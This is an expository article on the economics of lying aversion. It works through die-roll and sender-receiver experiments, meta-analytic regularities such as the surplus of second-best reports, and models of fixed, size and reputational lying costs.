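# Why people avoid the most profitable lie: the cost of lying, the wish to look honest and the need to be believed

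## The die-roll experiment and the puzzle of the partial lie

Lying aversion is the reluctance to tell a lie that would pay. Economists study it because much of economic life depends on information that only one side has, as when a shopkeeper reports her income to the tax office, a doctor states a diagnosis or an expert gives advice. For decades their models assumed that people care only about money, so anyone safe from detection would make whatever report paid best. Experiments since the early 2000s have contradicted that assumption. Many people tell the truth even when lying would earn them more and, more oddly, some of those who lie claim less than they could have.

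Economists have offered four explanations for why people avoid the most profitable lie. People may dislike telling a small lie as much as a large one. They may dislike larger lies more. They may mind being taken for liars, whether or not they mind lying. Or they may prefer a claim that others will believe. Most of the evidence comes from one simple experiment and its many variants.

### A die that nobody else sees

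Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced the design in *Lies in Disguise* (2008; journal version 2013). The sessions ran in Zurich between 2004 and 2007, at the end of unrelated experiments, and took less than ten minutes. Each student got a six-sided die and read on a screen that filling in a questionnaire would earn a small extra payment, which would depend on the roll. A roll of one to five paid that many Swiss francs (a franc was then worth about 80 US cents), and a six paid nothing. The student rolled, remembered the first number, typed it in and collected the money in cash.

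The experimenters designed the task to make lying safe and easy. They stayed out of the room and asked students to roll at least twice, to check that the die was fair, though only the first roll counted. The number left face up at the end therefore didn't show what the first roll had been, and a student who wanted to claim a five might well have seen one on a later roll. Students who rolled a six had a further excuse to lie, since they could feel unfairly treated when the highest number paid nothing.

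The true value, *i*, is the amount the first roll is worth, and the report, *j*, is the amount the student claims. A six counts as zero, so both run from 0 to 5. A maximal lie is a false report of the number that pays most. A partial lie is a false report that pays more than the truth but less than the maximum, such as claiming a four after rolling a one.

Nobody can tell whether any single student lied. The inference works only for the group. A fair die lands on each face one time in six, so honest students would report each amount about 16.7% of the time, and a departure too large for chance must come from false reports. These are the reports of the 389 students who played the basic version for the first time:

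| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Share if everyone were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The surpluses at four and five add up to about 29 percentage points so, sampling error aside, at least that share of the students lied. The true figure is probably higher, because some lies cancel out in the totals. If one student rolls a two and reports a three, and another rolls a three and reports a four, the totals are the same as if a single student had rolled a two and reported a four.

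Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi use the lowest-paying report to estimate how many students were honest. A six paid zero francs, so nobody gained by falsely reporting one, and those who reported a six presumably rolled it. About 16.7% of the students must have rolled a six, and 6.4% reported one, so 39% of those who rolled a six told the truth. Since chance alone decides who rolls a six, the same share should hold for the whole group.

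The 39% includes only students who stay honest when honesty costs them the most money. A student who would lie after a six but tell the truth after a three is not counted. If a few people lied downwards to look honest, the estimate is too high. It is also imprecise, because it rests on 25 students, and the usual margin of error runs from about 24% to 53%. Two smaller groups, which the experimenters ran side by side, show how much the estimate can vary. At ordinary stakes, 2 of 79 students reported zero, which would put the honest share at 15%. At triple stakes, 9 of 80 did, which would put it at 68%.

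Similar arithmetic for the highest payoff gives an upper limit on the share of pure money-maximisers, who would claim five francs whatever they rolled. In Zurich 35.0% of students claimed five. Students who rolled a five account for 16.7 percentage points of that, and students who rolled another number account for the remaining 18.3. About five sixths of maximisers would have rolled another number, so maximisers can make up at most 18.3 × 6/5, or 22%, of the students.

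About two students in five were neither honest (39%) nor money-maximisers (22%). The clearest sign of them is that students reported fours more than ten percentage points more often than honest reporting would produce. Honest students report a four only when they roll it, and money-maximisers never report one. Khalmetski and Sliwka (2017), in *Disguising Lies*, call this over-reporting of numbers that pay less than the maximum the main empirical puzzle of the experiment.

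### Attempts to make the pattern go away

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi varied the set-up in several ways, and partial lying persisted each time. With all payments tripled, 28% still claimed the second-best amount. In another version, a four paid 4.90 francs instead of 4, which made the partial lie almost as profitable as the maximal one, but the reports did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary version. The same was true when the unclaimed part of the five francs went to another student instead of staying with the experimenters. These comparisons involved between 78 and 128 students per group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

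The most informative variant, a double-anonymous version, tested whether students were protecting their reputation with the experimenters. In the ordinary version nobody could know what a student had rolled, but the experimenters knew what she had claimed and might suspect her if she claimed a five. In the new version, each student drew an envelope holding five one-franc coins and an empty second envelope. She took out the coins she said she had won, sealed the rest in the spare envelope and dropped it in a box by the door, so no one could connect a claim with a person. If students had been passing up the fifth franc only to look good to the experimenters, the share claiming a four should have fallen back to about one in six. It was 24%, compared with 29% among students who left their envelopes on their desks, and the difference was well within chance. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi took this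 as a sign that people protect their opinion of themselves, though they allowed that students might also have cared how the group as a whole would look.

Some of the fours may have nothing to do with lying. When 34 students could simply choose a payment between zero and five francs, with no die to report, 29 took five, four took four and one took a single franc. A few people seem to take less than they could to avoid looking greedy. The group is too small to estimate how much of the surplus of fours this could explain.

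Sixty other participants read the instructions and guessed what people had reported, earning more for more accurate guesses. The 41 who were new to the task guessed on average that 28% had claimed five and 17% had claimed four. A four therefore looked quite ordinary to newcomers, although it was actually the second most inflated number. Someone who lied by claiming a four had some reason to expect the lie to go unnoticed.

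Experience changed behaviour. On their second visit, 77% of the 111 returning students claimed four or five, up from 52% on the first, and only an estimated 27% were honest. But partial lying continued, with a quarter of them claiming four.

### Ninety studies

A result from one experiment with Zurich students may not hold elsewhere. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, collected every study they could find that used the same design or a similar one, such as a private coin toss. The version they published in 2019 covers 90 studies with 429 treatments, 44,390 people and 47 countries. More than half of the participants were students; the others included children, bankers and nuns. The original researchers supplied raw data for 54 of the studies.

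Payments and outcomes differ between studies, so the three economists converted every report to a score on a common scale, called the standardised report. Here π is the payment a report brings, E is the average payment honest reporting would bring, and π_max and π_min are the highest and lowest possible payments. A report that pays at least E scores (π − E) / (π_max − E), and one that pays less scores (π − E) / (E − π_min). The best-paid report scores +1, the worst-paid −1, and a group of honest people averages 0. On a six-sided die the possible scores are −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

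The average over all studies is 0.234. It would be 1 if everyone maximised their payment, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the top payment were one dollar and honest reporting earned 50 cents on average, participants would take home about 62 cents. The Zurich students in the original experiment score about 0.41, so they were rather less honest than most. The average does not measure how many people lied, because a few maximal lies and many small ones can produce the same figure.

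Abeler and colleagues draw four regularities from the pooled data:

1. The average report stays well below the maximum.
2. People do not all settle on the same report. In almost every die experiment each of the six numbers turns up, even the ones that pay least.
3. Where all outcomes are equally likely, a better-paid report is at least as common as a worse-paid one.
4. Where there are more than three possible outcomes, some reports below the maximum occur more often than an honest population would make them. On a die, the second-best report exceeds one in six in almost all experiments.

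The last of these matters most for theory. A mixture of people who never lie and people who always claim the maximum would produce the other three patterns, namely an average somewhere in the middle, a spread of reports, and equal shares for every number except the highest, which would have a larger share. But such a mixture can't raise the second-best number's share above what honest reporting would give, so some people must be telling partial lies.

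Stakes make surprisingly little difference. The most that a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and neither the average report nor the distribution of reports changed as the stakes rose. No country came near maximal lying; the highest national averages are around 0.5. Average behaviour also stayed the same when people reported repeatedly within a single experiment, in some cases up to 60 times. The Zurich students did lie more on their second visit, but that was a separate session. Repeated reports also allow a rough judgement of individuals, because a person is very unlikely to win dozens of coin tosses in a row by luck. On the website that presents the data, Abeler and colleagues report that fewer than one in 20 participants always claimed the winning side.

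The figure of 0.234 may be off as a measure of how honest people are in general. *The Truth About Lies* (2019), a separate meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, reports substantial publication bias in almost all measures of dishonest behaviour, and more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies. It also reports that liars exaggerate their results considerably more in die-roll tasks than in tasks where people mark their own test answers. The surplus of second-best reports is harder to attribute to selective publication, because it recurs in nearly every die experiment.

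### Accounting for a report

A theory of lying has to explain why some people do not lie at all and why some of those who lie do not tell the most profitable lie. Economists call whether people lie the extensive margin and how far they lie the intensive margin. Several theories get only one of the two right.

The proposed explanations fit into one line of accounts. For a person who has seen *i* and considers reporting *j*, the value of the report is

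U(i, j) = v(j) − [t + c(i, j)] × L − α × [1 − ρ(j)]

where L equals 1 if *j* is a lie and 0 if it is the truth. The first term, v(j), is the money. The fixed lying cost, *t*, is a loss that the person feels for any lie, whatever its size, and it differs between people. The size cost, c(i, j), grows with the distance between the true value and the report, or with the money gained. The last term is about reputation. The credibility of a report, ρ(j), is the probability, given how everyone behaves, that someone who makes this report is telling the truth; 1 − ρ(j) is therefore the probability that the audience thinks it a lie. The weight α measures how much the person minds that. An honest person pays this last cost too if she has the bad luck to roll a number that liars favour. Khalmetski and Sliwka build their main model from this formula without the size cost.

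The audience is whoever sees the report and judges it. It may be an experimenter, a tax official or the person who made the report, looking back on what she did. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi used this last kind of audience to explain their sealed-envelope results. How much an outside audience can know depends on the version of the experiment. In an unobserved game, such as the private die roll, the experimenter never learns the true value and must judge the report from ρ(j) alone. In an observed game, such as one where a computer draws and stores the number, the experimenter can find out the true value, so the probability of a lie becomes either 0 or 1. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, ran both versions and found more partial lies in the unobserved one.

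An invented example shows how the terms work against each other. Suppose a student has rolled a six and can report it truthfully or claim a four or a five. Her fixed cost of lying is 1 franc, her size cost is a quarter of a franc for each franc she gains, and her α is 4. The audience believes all reports of a six, 70% of fours and 50% of fives.

- The truth is worth 0 to her.
- A five is worth 5 − 1 − 1.25 − 4 × 0.5 = 0.75.
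- A four is worth 4 − 1 − 1 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.80, so she tells a partial lie.

If her α is 3 instead of 4, the value of reporting a five rises to 1.25 while the value of reporting a four reaches only 1.10, so she tells the maximal lie. If her α is 4 but her fixed cost doubles, both lies are worth less than zero, so she reports the six she rolled.

The formula leaves out some motives, such as the dislike of seeming greedy and the wish to do as others do. The next sections discuss its terms in turn, beginning with *t*. The reputation term takes more than one section because ρ(j) depends on what everybody else reports and economists disagree about what the audience is judging.

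## A fixed cost for telling any lie

The simplest model of lying aversion keeps two terms of the formula, the money and the fixed cost *t*. Suppose a report of *j* pays *j* francs. The truth is then worth *i* to someone who has seen *i*, and a false report of *j* is worth *j* − *t*. Since every lie costs her the same, she may as well claim the maximum if she lies at all. On a scale from 0 to 5 she lies when

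5 − i > t

For a person whose fixed cost is 2.5 francs, falsely reporting a five is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 francs whatever she rolled, so she lies after any roll that pays less than that.

| True value | Gain from claiming 5 | Worth of the truth | Worth of a false 5 | Her report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
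| 5 | none | 5 | not a lie | 5 |

After a two, she gains three francs by claiming a five, which is more than the lie costs her. After a three, she would gain only two, so she stays honest. She never falsely claims a four, because that lie is worth 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 francs, one less than a false five. A different *t* would change how often she lies, but not this one-franc difference.

If everyone had this same cost, nobody would report zero, one or two, and two thirds of all reports would be fives. In real die-roll experiments, people report all six numbers, so the cost must differ between people.

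### When the cost differs between people

Let F(x) be the share of people whose fixed cost is below x. Someone who sees *i* lies if her cost is below 5 − *i*, so the share of people who lie after seeing *i* is F(5 − *i*). F never falls as x rises, so lying is at least as common after a low roll as after a high one. People with no cost claim five every time. People whose cost is above five francs never lie in this game. Everyone in between lies after low rolls and tells the truth after high ones.

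With a fair die, the expected share of each report is

- for any *j* below 5: (1/6) × [1 − F(5 − j)]
- for 5: (1/6) × [1 + F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + F(4) + F(5)]

These two lines reproduce every pattern in the pooled data except the surplus of second-best reports. The first line can never exceed one sixth, but 27.2% of the students in Zurich claimed a four, the second-best report.

The model cannot explain how many students in Zurich reported a four. If 39% of those who rolled a zero were honest, the other 61% lied. The same calculation gives a share of liars of 57% after a one, 30% after a two and 24% after a three, which falls steadily, as the model requires. After a four it gives minus 63%, and no choice of F can produce a negative share. The model also predicts too many fives. Even if everyone who rolled a four had told the truth, 45.5% of students would have reported a five, because the model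 assumes that everyone who lied about a lower roll claimed a five, but only 35.0% of students reported one.

A fixed cost therefore cannot explain partial lies. It could still explain why many people don't lie at all.

### Two kinds of people

Much of the early evidence comes from games with a second player. In *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), Uri Gneezy gave one player, the sender, private information about two options, one better for the sender and the other better for the receiver. The sender sent the receiver a message, and the receiver then chose the option that set both players' earnings. *Measuring lying aversion* (2013), by Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia, reports that 52% of senders lied when a successful lie would earn them an extra $10 and cost the receiver $10, but only 17% lied when it would earn them an extra $1 and still cost the receiver $10. Gneezy concluded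 that people dislike lying to different degrees and weigh that dislike against the consequences.

Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, showed that the same data fit a simpler hypothesis, that some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the result. In the model, *t* is then either infinite or zero. Lying can still become rarer when the gain shrinks, because a person with no objection to lying may not want to take 10 dollars from a stranger to gain one. If 45% of people never lie, Gneezy's two figures imply that nearly everyone wants the result of the first lie and about a third want the result of the second. Hurkens and Kartik ran similar experiments and could not reject the hypothesis either, though that is weak support for it, since costs that vary more gradually from person to person might have fitted too.

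Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, argue instead that guilt towards the receiver fits Gneezy's results better than a fixed cost of lying, which they count among the plausible models that do not adequately explain them. Part of the disagreement is about what else to assume alongside the fixed cost, because Hurkens and Kartik also let people care about what the receiver gets.

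Another weakness of games of this type is that counting true messages overstates how many people have a high *t*. A sender who expects the receiver to disbelieve her can deceive by telling the truth. When Matthias Sutter repeated Gneezy's experiment and asked senders what they expected, he found that a significant fraction were doing this.

### Lies that leave the other player no worse off

López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2012), in *Why do people tell the truth?*, removed both complications. A sender saw a green or a blue circle and reported its colour to another participant. The sender earned 15 euros for reporting green and 14 for reporting blue, whatever the true colour. The receiver got 10 euros in every case and had nothing to decide, so a lie could not hurt her or disappoint her about her earnings, and the sender didn't need to guess how she would react.

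The 258 students in Madrid chose a message for each colour before they knew which one would appear. About 39% planned to announce both colours truthfully, which meant giving up a euro if the circle was blue, and 51% planned to say green either way. The chance of a blue circle was 25% in half the sessions and 75% in the other half. A receiver has more reason to expect a lie when blue is likely, so people who are honest only because others expect it of them should have lied more in the 75% sessions. But the honest share was nearly the same in both sets of sessions, at 38% and 39%.

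Honest students expected more honesty from others. On average, they guessed that 54% of participants would lie about a blue circle, while those who always said green guessed 84%. López-Pérez and Spiegelman asked for these guesses after the students had chosen, and caution that people may assume others behave as they do.

Another 8% planned to announce blue even after seeing green, a lie that would lose them money. One of them explained that blue was the more likely colour, so the receiver would probably think him sincere. The receiver never saw the circle, so a sender who cared only about the receiver's opinion would have sent the same message for both colours. The 39% let their message depend on the truth, which suggests that the lie itself bothered them. But they may have wanted to look honest to the experimenters, because the computer recorded each student's full plan. The sum at stake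 was also small, so the result can show only that about two students in five had a *t* above one euro.

Vanberg, in *Who never tells a lie?*, doubts that anyone objects to every lie. Erat and Gneezy (2012) had found that 35% of senders told the truth about a die roll even though both players would earn 30 dollars instead of 20 if the receiver guessed the number wrong. Vanberg repeated the experiment with 106 senders and also asked what they expected the receiver to do. A similar share, 32 senders (30%), told the truth, but 24 of them thought the receiver would not follow their message, in which case telling the truth was more profitable.

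Vanberg then put 36 students in pairs whose members always earned the same amount, which gave receivers a reason to trust the message. In half the rounds, both would get 12 euros instead of 6 if the receiver guessed wrong. Senders lied in all 72 decisions they made in those rounds. A second experiment with 40 people gave the same result whenever the receiver had promised to follow the message.

Samples of this size could miss people with an infinite cost of lying if such people were rare, but would be very unlikely to if they made up two-fifths of the population. A finite cost could explain both sets of results. Someone whose *t* is 3 euros would be honest in Madrid, where a lie gained her one euro, and would lie in Vanberg's experiment, where it gained her six euros and her partner another six. Vanberg suggests instead that people follow the rule against lying pragmatically, and drop it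 when it plainly serves no purpose. On that view, *t* depends on the situation as well as the person.

### The price of one lie

If everyone were either incorruptible or indifferent to lying, changing the gain from a lie would not change whether people told it, provided no one else's money was involved. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, tested this with 261 students in Zurich, each of whom played a chief executive announcing a company's earnings. True earnings were 31 cents a share. The market, played by a computer, expected 35, and accounting rules permitted either announcement. Announcing 35 always paid 1.50 francs. Announcing 31 paid one of five amounts, from 0.30 to 1.50 francs, and each student made a choice for all five.

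| Cost of telling the truth (francs) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share telling the truth | 82.0% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 23.0% | 21.1% |

The first drop proves little, because people who don't mind lying have no reason to prefer either announcement when honesty is free. Gibson and colleagues reject any mixture of two fixed types because of the fall from 52.1% to 21.1%.

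A distribution of fixed costs can account for these numbers. The lie is the same in every column, so each figure is the share of students whose *t* exceeds the price in that column. By subtraction, 30% had a cost between zero and 0.30 francs, 21% between 0.30 and 0.60, 10% between 0.60 and 1.20, and 21% above 1.20. The remaining 18% announced 35 cents when doing so gained them nothing. Gibson and colleagues allow for a negative cost of lying in such cases, though some of these students may instead have wanted to meet the market's expectation.

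Even the most honest fifth might lie for enough money. Dogan, Morishima and colleagues (2016), in *Prefrontal connections express individual differences in intrinsic resistance to trading off honesty*, gave 32 people the same task in a brain scanner, where being honest cost them up to 4 francs. Honest choices fell from 86.9% when honesty cost nothing to 14.4% when it cost the most.

Reading the table as a distribution of *t* assumes that each person's cost stays the same as the gain changes. Gibson and colleagues have some evidence against this. They asked students how strongly they believed that truthfulness should not be traded for money, and the price of honesty mattered less to those who believed it strongly. They infer that the gain and the dislike of lying interact within a person. But a referee used simulated data to show that the same statistical pattern can appear when costs are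 fixed and a tenth of people make mistakes, so the inference is not secure.

Repeated choices show more directly how individuals behave. In the game that Gneezy and colleagues designed, a sender saw a number from one to six and earned more the higher the number she reported, while a receiver who believed a false report lost money. In each of 24 rounds, the 36 senders chose a report for every possible number. Of these plans, 33% were fully truthful, 28% claimed six whatever the number, and 23% exaggerated low numbers but reported high ones truthfully. A fixed cost of lying would produce roughly these three plans if it were high, zero and intermediate, respectively. Over the last six rounds, 19% of senders were always honest and 22% always exaggerated, but only three people (8%) consistently lied about low numbers alone. Senders also told some partial lies, in at least a tenth of decisions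 after a one, two or three.

### Higher stakes

If fixed costs vary from person to person, larger payments should tempt more people to lie. The pooled data from 90 studies show no such effect, and neither does an experiment by Duch, Laroze and Zakharov (2018), in *Once a liar always a liar?*. They had 1,080 people in Britain, Russia and Chile earn money by adding numbers and then declare their income. A share of the declared amount, 10%, 20% or 30% in most sessions, went into a pot for a group of four. Over ten rounds, 35% of participants declared nothing at least eight times, 24% consistently hid part of their income, and 20% were honest at least eight times. These percentages did not change with the deduction rate.

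Duch and colleagues conclude that few people have lying costs in the middle range, which is close to Hurkens and Kartik's picture and hard to reconcile with the results from the Zurich executives. The studies' designs may explain some of the difference. Gibson and colleagues showed each student all five prices, which invites people to name the price at which they would lie. Duch and colleagues varied the rate between sessions, so each participant saw only one. The 24% who hid only part of their income don't fit a fixed cost, however that cost varies between people.

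The prediction fails in the other direction when the stakes are very high. In *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) had 560 people in Rennes report a number from one to six, which the computer also recorded, in each of 20 rounds. The reports paid 10 to 60 cents in one version, 1 to 6 euros in another and 4 to 24 euros in a third. Someone with a *t* of 3 euros who sees a one should tell the truth in the lowest-paying version, where she can gain only 50 cents by lying, and lie in the other two, where she can gain 5 and 20 euros. If the cost of lying is fixed, higher payments should not make anyone honest, yet lying was sharply less common in the highest-paying version than in the other two.

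Le Maux and colleagues keep a fixed cost that varies between people but add a second cost that rises with the payoff claimed, because they assume people worry more about their reputation when they claim more. They cite an experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) in which lying increased with the payoff once participants had no reason to fear exposure. Fixed costs that vary between people predict this increase, but a fear of exposure that grows with the payoff could hide it in other experiments.

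## Costs that grow with the size of the lie

Under a fixed cost, claiming one franc too many feels as bad as claiming five too many. If bigger lies feel worse, a person might stop somewhere between the truth and the maximum, as many students in Zurich seem to have done. The size cost, *c(i, j)*, adds this effect of a lie's size to the formula.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) models advice from a sender whose cost of lying grows with the size of the lie. The sender knows a number, makes a claim about it, and wants the receiver to think it is higher than it is. Telling the truth costs her least, and each further step from the truth costs more than the last. In one of Kartik's examples, the cost is the square of the distance between the claim and the truth, (j − i)², so a lie of two steps costs four times as much as a lie of one.

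In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts their claims. The receiver would discount an honest claim too, so senders exaggerate even though lying is costly and doesn't systematically fool the receiver. Senders with different low numbers make different claims, so the receiver can work out the truth. Senders with high numbers run out of room to exaggerate, so their claims bunch near the top of the scale. Claims come closer to the truth as the cost of lying rises. Kartik gives the example of a stock analyst who tends to recommend a company's shares too warmly when her firm does business with that company.

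Kartik gives several reasons why lying might be costly. An auditor may catch a taxpayer who lies, a manager has to spend time and money doctoring the accounts, and people may simply dislike lying. The die-roll experiment rules out the first two. The experimenter also pays every claim in full, so nobody discounts the claims. Any remaining cost that grows with the size of the lie must come from how the liar feels about it.

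The size of a lie can mean two things here. Kartik measures the distance between the true value and the claim. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating*, use the money gained, so in their version a report below the truth costs nothing. The two measures coincide when every step on the scale pays one franc more, as in Zurich. (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel add a third, the likelihood of the claim, which a later section takes up.)

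### The shape of the cost

Suppose that each dollar gained by lying causes θ dollars' worth of discomfort. A lie that gains *g* dollars is then worth

g − θg = (1 − θ) × g

If θ is below 1, each extra dollar claimed adds less than a dollar to the cost of lying, so the person claims the maximum. If θ is above 1, each extra dollar adds more than a dollar to that cost, so she tells the truth. She is indifferent between the truth and all the lies above it only if θ is exactly 1. A linear size cost therefore gives the same two kinds of people as a fixed cost that is either zero or infinite, and a mixture of the two cannot produce the surplus of fours.

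Adding a fixed cost *t* to the linear cost doesn't help. She then lies when (1 − θ) × g exceeds *t*, or equivalently when *g* exceeds t / (1 − θ). Her reports are therefore the same as those of someone with a larger fixed cost and no size cost.

Partial lies need a cost that accelerates. In the Dufwenbergs' example, each step on the scale pays *T* dollars, and a lie of *d* steps is worth

T·d − (2/9) × (T·d)²

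| Steps above the truth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the lie when a step pays $1 | 0 | 0.78 | **1.11** | 1.00 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| Worth of the lie when a step pays $2 | 0 | **1.11** | 0.44 | −2.00 | −6.22 | −12.22 |

The best lie is two steps when a step pays one dollar and one step when it pays two. She takes two dollars either way, because beyond $2.25 another dollar brings more discomfort than it is worth. On a scale from 0 to 5 with one-dollar steps, she reports *i* + 2 or 5, whichever is smaller. (The working paper prints "max" where this rule needs "min". Taken literally, the printed version would send some people off the top of the scale.)

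The two measures in the example predict different responses to higher stakes. If discomfort depends on the money, higher stakes should shorten this person's lie, and she should stop lying once a step pays more than $4.50. If it depends on the distance, the cost is (2/9) × d² whatever the stakes, and doubling the pay per step should lengthen her lie from two steps to four or five, which are equally good. The pooled data from 90 studies show neither change. In the Rennes experiment, lying was rarer at four euros a step than at one, which fits the money version, but a fear of exposure would also explain it.

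A more awkward problem is that an accelerating cost gives partial lies without giving a surplus of fours. Someone who always exaggerates by two steps claims a four only after a two. Someone who always exaggerates by one step claims it only after a three, and an honest person only after a four. However the population divides between these types, nobody claims a four after more than one roll in six, so fours can't make up more than a sixth of all reports. Adding a fixed cost changes this:

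| True value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, linear cost, θ below 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Report, linear cost, θ above 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Report, quadratic cost | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Report, quadratic cost plus a fixed cost of $1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With a fixed cost of one dollar, a one-step lie is no longer worth telling, since it was worth only 78 cents before. A two-step lie is still barely worth telling. After a four, the only lie left is one step long, so she tells the truth, but after a two she lies and claims a four. She therefore reports a four after two of the six possible rolls. This happens only if the fixed cost is between 78 cents and $1.11, a narrow range that may differ for other people.

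So the two costs together could in principle account for the Zurich results. Unlike a fixed cost, they also imply that among people who lie, those who saw higher numbers should report higher numbers, as the last two rows of the table show. Nobody can check this when the die roll is private.

### Liars whose number the computer knew

The observed games of Gneezy and colleagues allow this check because the computer stored what each participant saw. Each participant clicked on one of ten boxes, saw what was behind it and was asked to report it. The payment, from 1 to 10 euros, depended only on the report.

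They ran three versions that differ in how far apart two outcomes can be. In Numbers, the boxes held the numbers one to ten and participants earned the number they reported, so a lie further from the true number also changed the payment more. In Numbers Mixed, the experimenters shuffled the payments among the numbers, so a well-paid lie might be close to the true number and a poorly paid one far from it. In Words, the boxes held words, which have no numerical distance between them, so money was the only measure of a lie's size.

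| | Numbers | Words | Numbers Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who lied | 26% | 33% | 27% |
| Liars who claimed the maximum | 68% | 91% | 80% |
| Participants who lied but claimed less than the maximum | 8% | 3% | 5% |

The last row multiplies the share of participants who lied by the share of liars who claimed less than the maximum. If people's discomfort at lying rose more and more steeply with the money they gained, partial lies should have been common in all three versions. In the Words version, where nothing else could have held liars back, only about one liar in eleven claimed less than the maximum.

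The figures for Numbers seem to give slightly more support to the idea that distance matters. More liars stopped short of the most profitable lie there than in Words, as one would expect if some people dislike claiming a number far from the one they saw. But the percentages describe only the liars, a quarter to a third of each group, so the gap between 68% and 91% is an imprecise estimate.

The direct test also counts against the idea that a lie costs more the further it is from the truth. In Numbers, the correlation between what liars saw and what they reported was 0.052, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If liars had raised the number they saw by a fixed amount, the correlation would have been well above zero, so their partial lies don't look like steps of any particular length. The correlation would also have been well above zero if liars had chosen arbitrarily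 among the better-paid numbers, because a person who has seen an eight can gain only by claiming a nine or a ten, while one who has seen a two can gain by claiming anything from three to ten.

The true value did affect whether people lied. Of those who saw a one, 47% lied, compared with 5% of those who saw a nine. We would expect this if lying has a fixed cost that differs between people, because a lie gains nine euros for someone who saw a one and only one euro for someone who saw a nine. Few liars had therefore seen high numbers, so the correlation is a weaker test than it first appears.

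Gneezy and colleagues conclude that the costs that depend on the size of a lie are small. Most people who lied told the most profitable lie, and the true outcome had no visible effect on what the other liars reported. They infer this from the data, not from their model, which assumes there are no strongly convex costs (costs that accelerate steeply as the lie grows, like the quadratic one). In the model, a liar stops short of the most profitable lie because of what others would think of her if she told it.

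Their conclusion seems right for people who lie when the experimenter can check, but less secure for everyone else. The person in the Dufwenbergs' example never gains more than about $1.13 net from a lie, however high the stakes. If she would give up $1.20 to avoid the experimenter knowing she lied, she will tell the truth every time. Someone with no size cost could gain up to nine euros and would need a much stronger deterrent. So people with size costs may report honestly in the observed game, leaving mainly people without such costs among the liars.

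A linear cost would also be undetectable in these data. Someone with a θ of one half would claim the maximum whenever she lied, and would lie less often than someone with a θ of zero. The experiments are therefore evidence against size costs that accelerate fast enough to make a liar stop short of the maximum, but they provide little evidence for or against milder ones.

### Keeping a good opinion of oneself

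Another explanation of partial lying, which Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), is that people cheat enough to profit but little enough to keep believing in their own integrity. They can do this by not thinking about their moral standards and by describing small acts of cheating to themselves in more comfortable terms.

In the formula, this is roughly a size cost with a threshold. Lies up to a certain size cost almost nothing, while larger ones, which a person cannot comfortably explain away, cost a great deal. Someone whose threshold is two steps makes the same reports as the person with the quadratic cost, so her reports should also rise with the truth.

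The best-known evidence is the first of the paper's six experiments. Participants solved number puzzles called matrices, and some of them had a chance and an incentive to overstate how many they had solved. Beforehand, half tried to recall the Ten Commandments and half tried to recall ten books they had read in high school. Among those who could cheat, the Commandments group reported 1.45 fewer solved matrices than the book group. The theory easily explains this, because a moral reminder makes it harder for people to ignore their own standards.

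The result did not replicate. Verschuere and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, combined 25 new runs of the experiment with 5,786 participants, all following a protocol fixed in advance. In the main analysis, which used 19 of the runs, people who could cheat reported 0.11 *more* matrices after the Commandments than after the books. The margin of error ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out an effect near the original one. FORRT's entry on *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the study and marks it as failed.

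The claim that failed was about reminders. People might still limit their lies to think well of themselves, even if recalling the Commandments doesn't make them more honest. But the theory has lost its most famous support. The general tendency to cheat a little remains, and every account of partial lying has to explain it.

A more basic objection is that a liar knows what she saw, whether or not a computer has stored it. If her opinion of herself keeps her lies small, it should do so in both kinds of game. Yet most liars in the observed games claimed the maximum, and the size of the other lies was unrelated to what the liars had seen. Partial lies were more common when the experimenter could not check.

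Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg suggest that people may judge themselves by how their behaviour would look if someone were watching, and not by whether they actually cheated. A student who claims a four in an empty room can then feel better than one who claims a five, because an imagined onlooker would suspect her less. This fits the sealed-envelope results from Zurich, where students still claimed fours when they were anonymous.

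The Dufwenbergs' model can also fit the observed games, if the imagined onlooker knows whatever a real one would. They point out that when the audience sees both the true value and the report, their model reduces to the linear size cost, under which people either report honestly or tell the maximal lie. Most participants in the observed games did roughly that.

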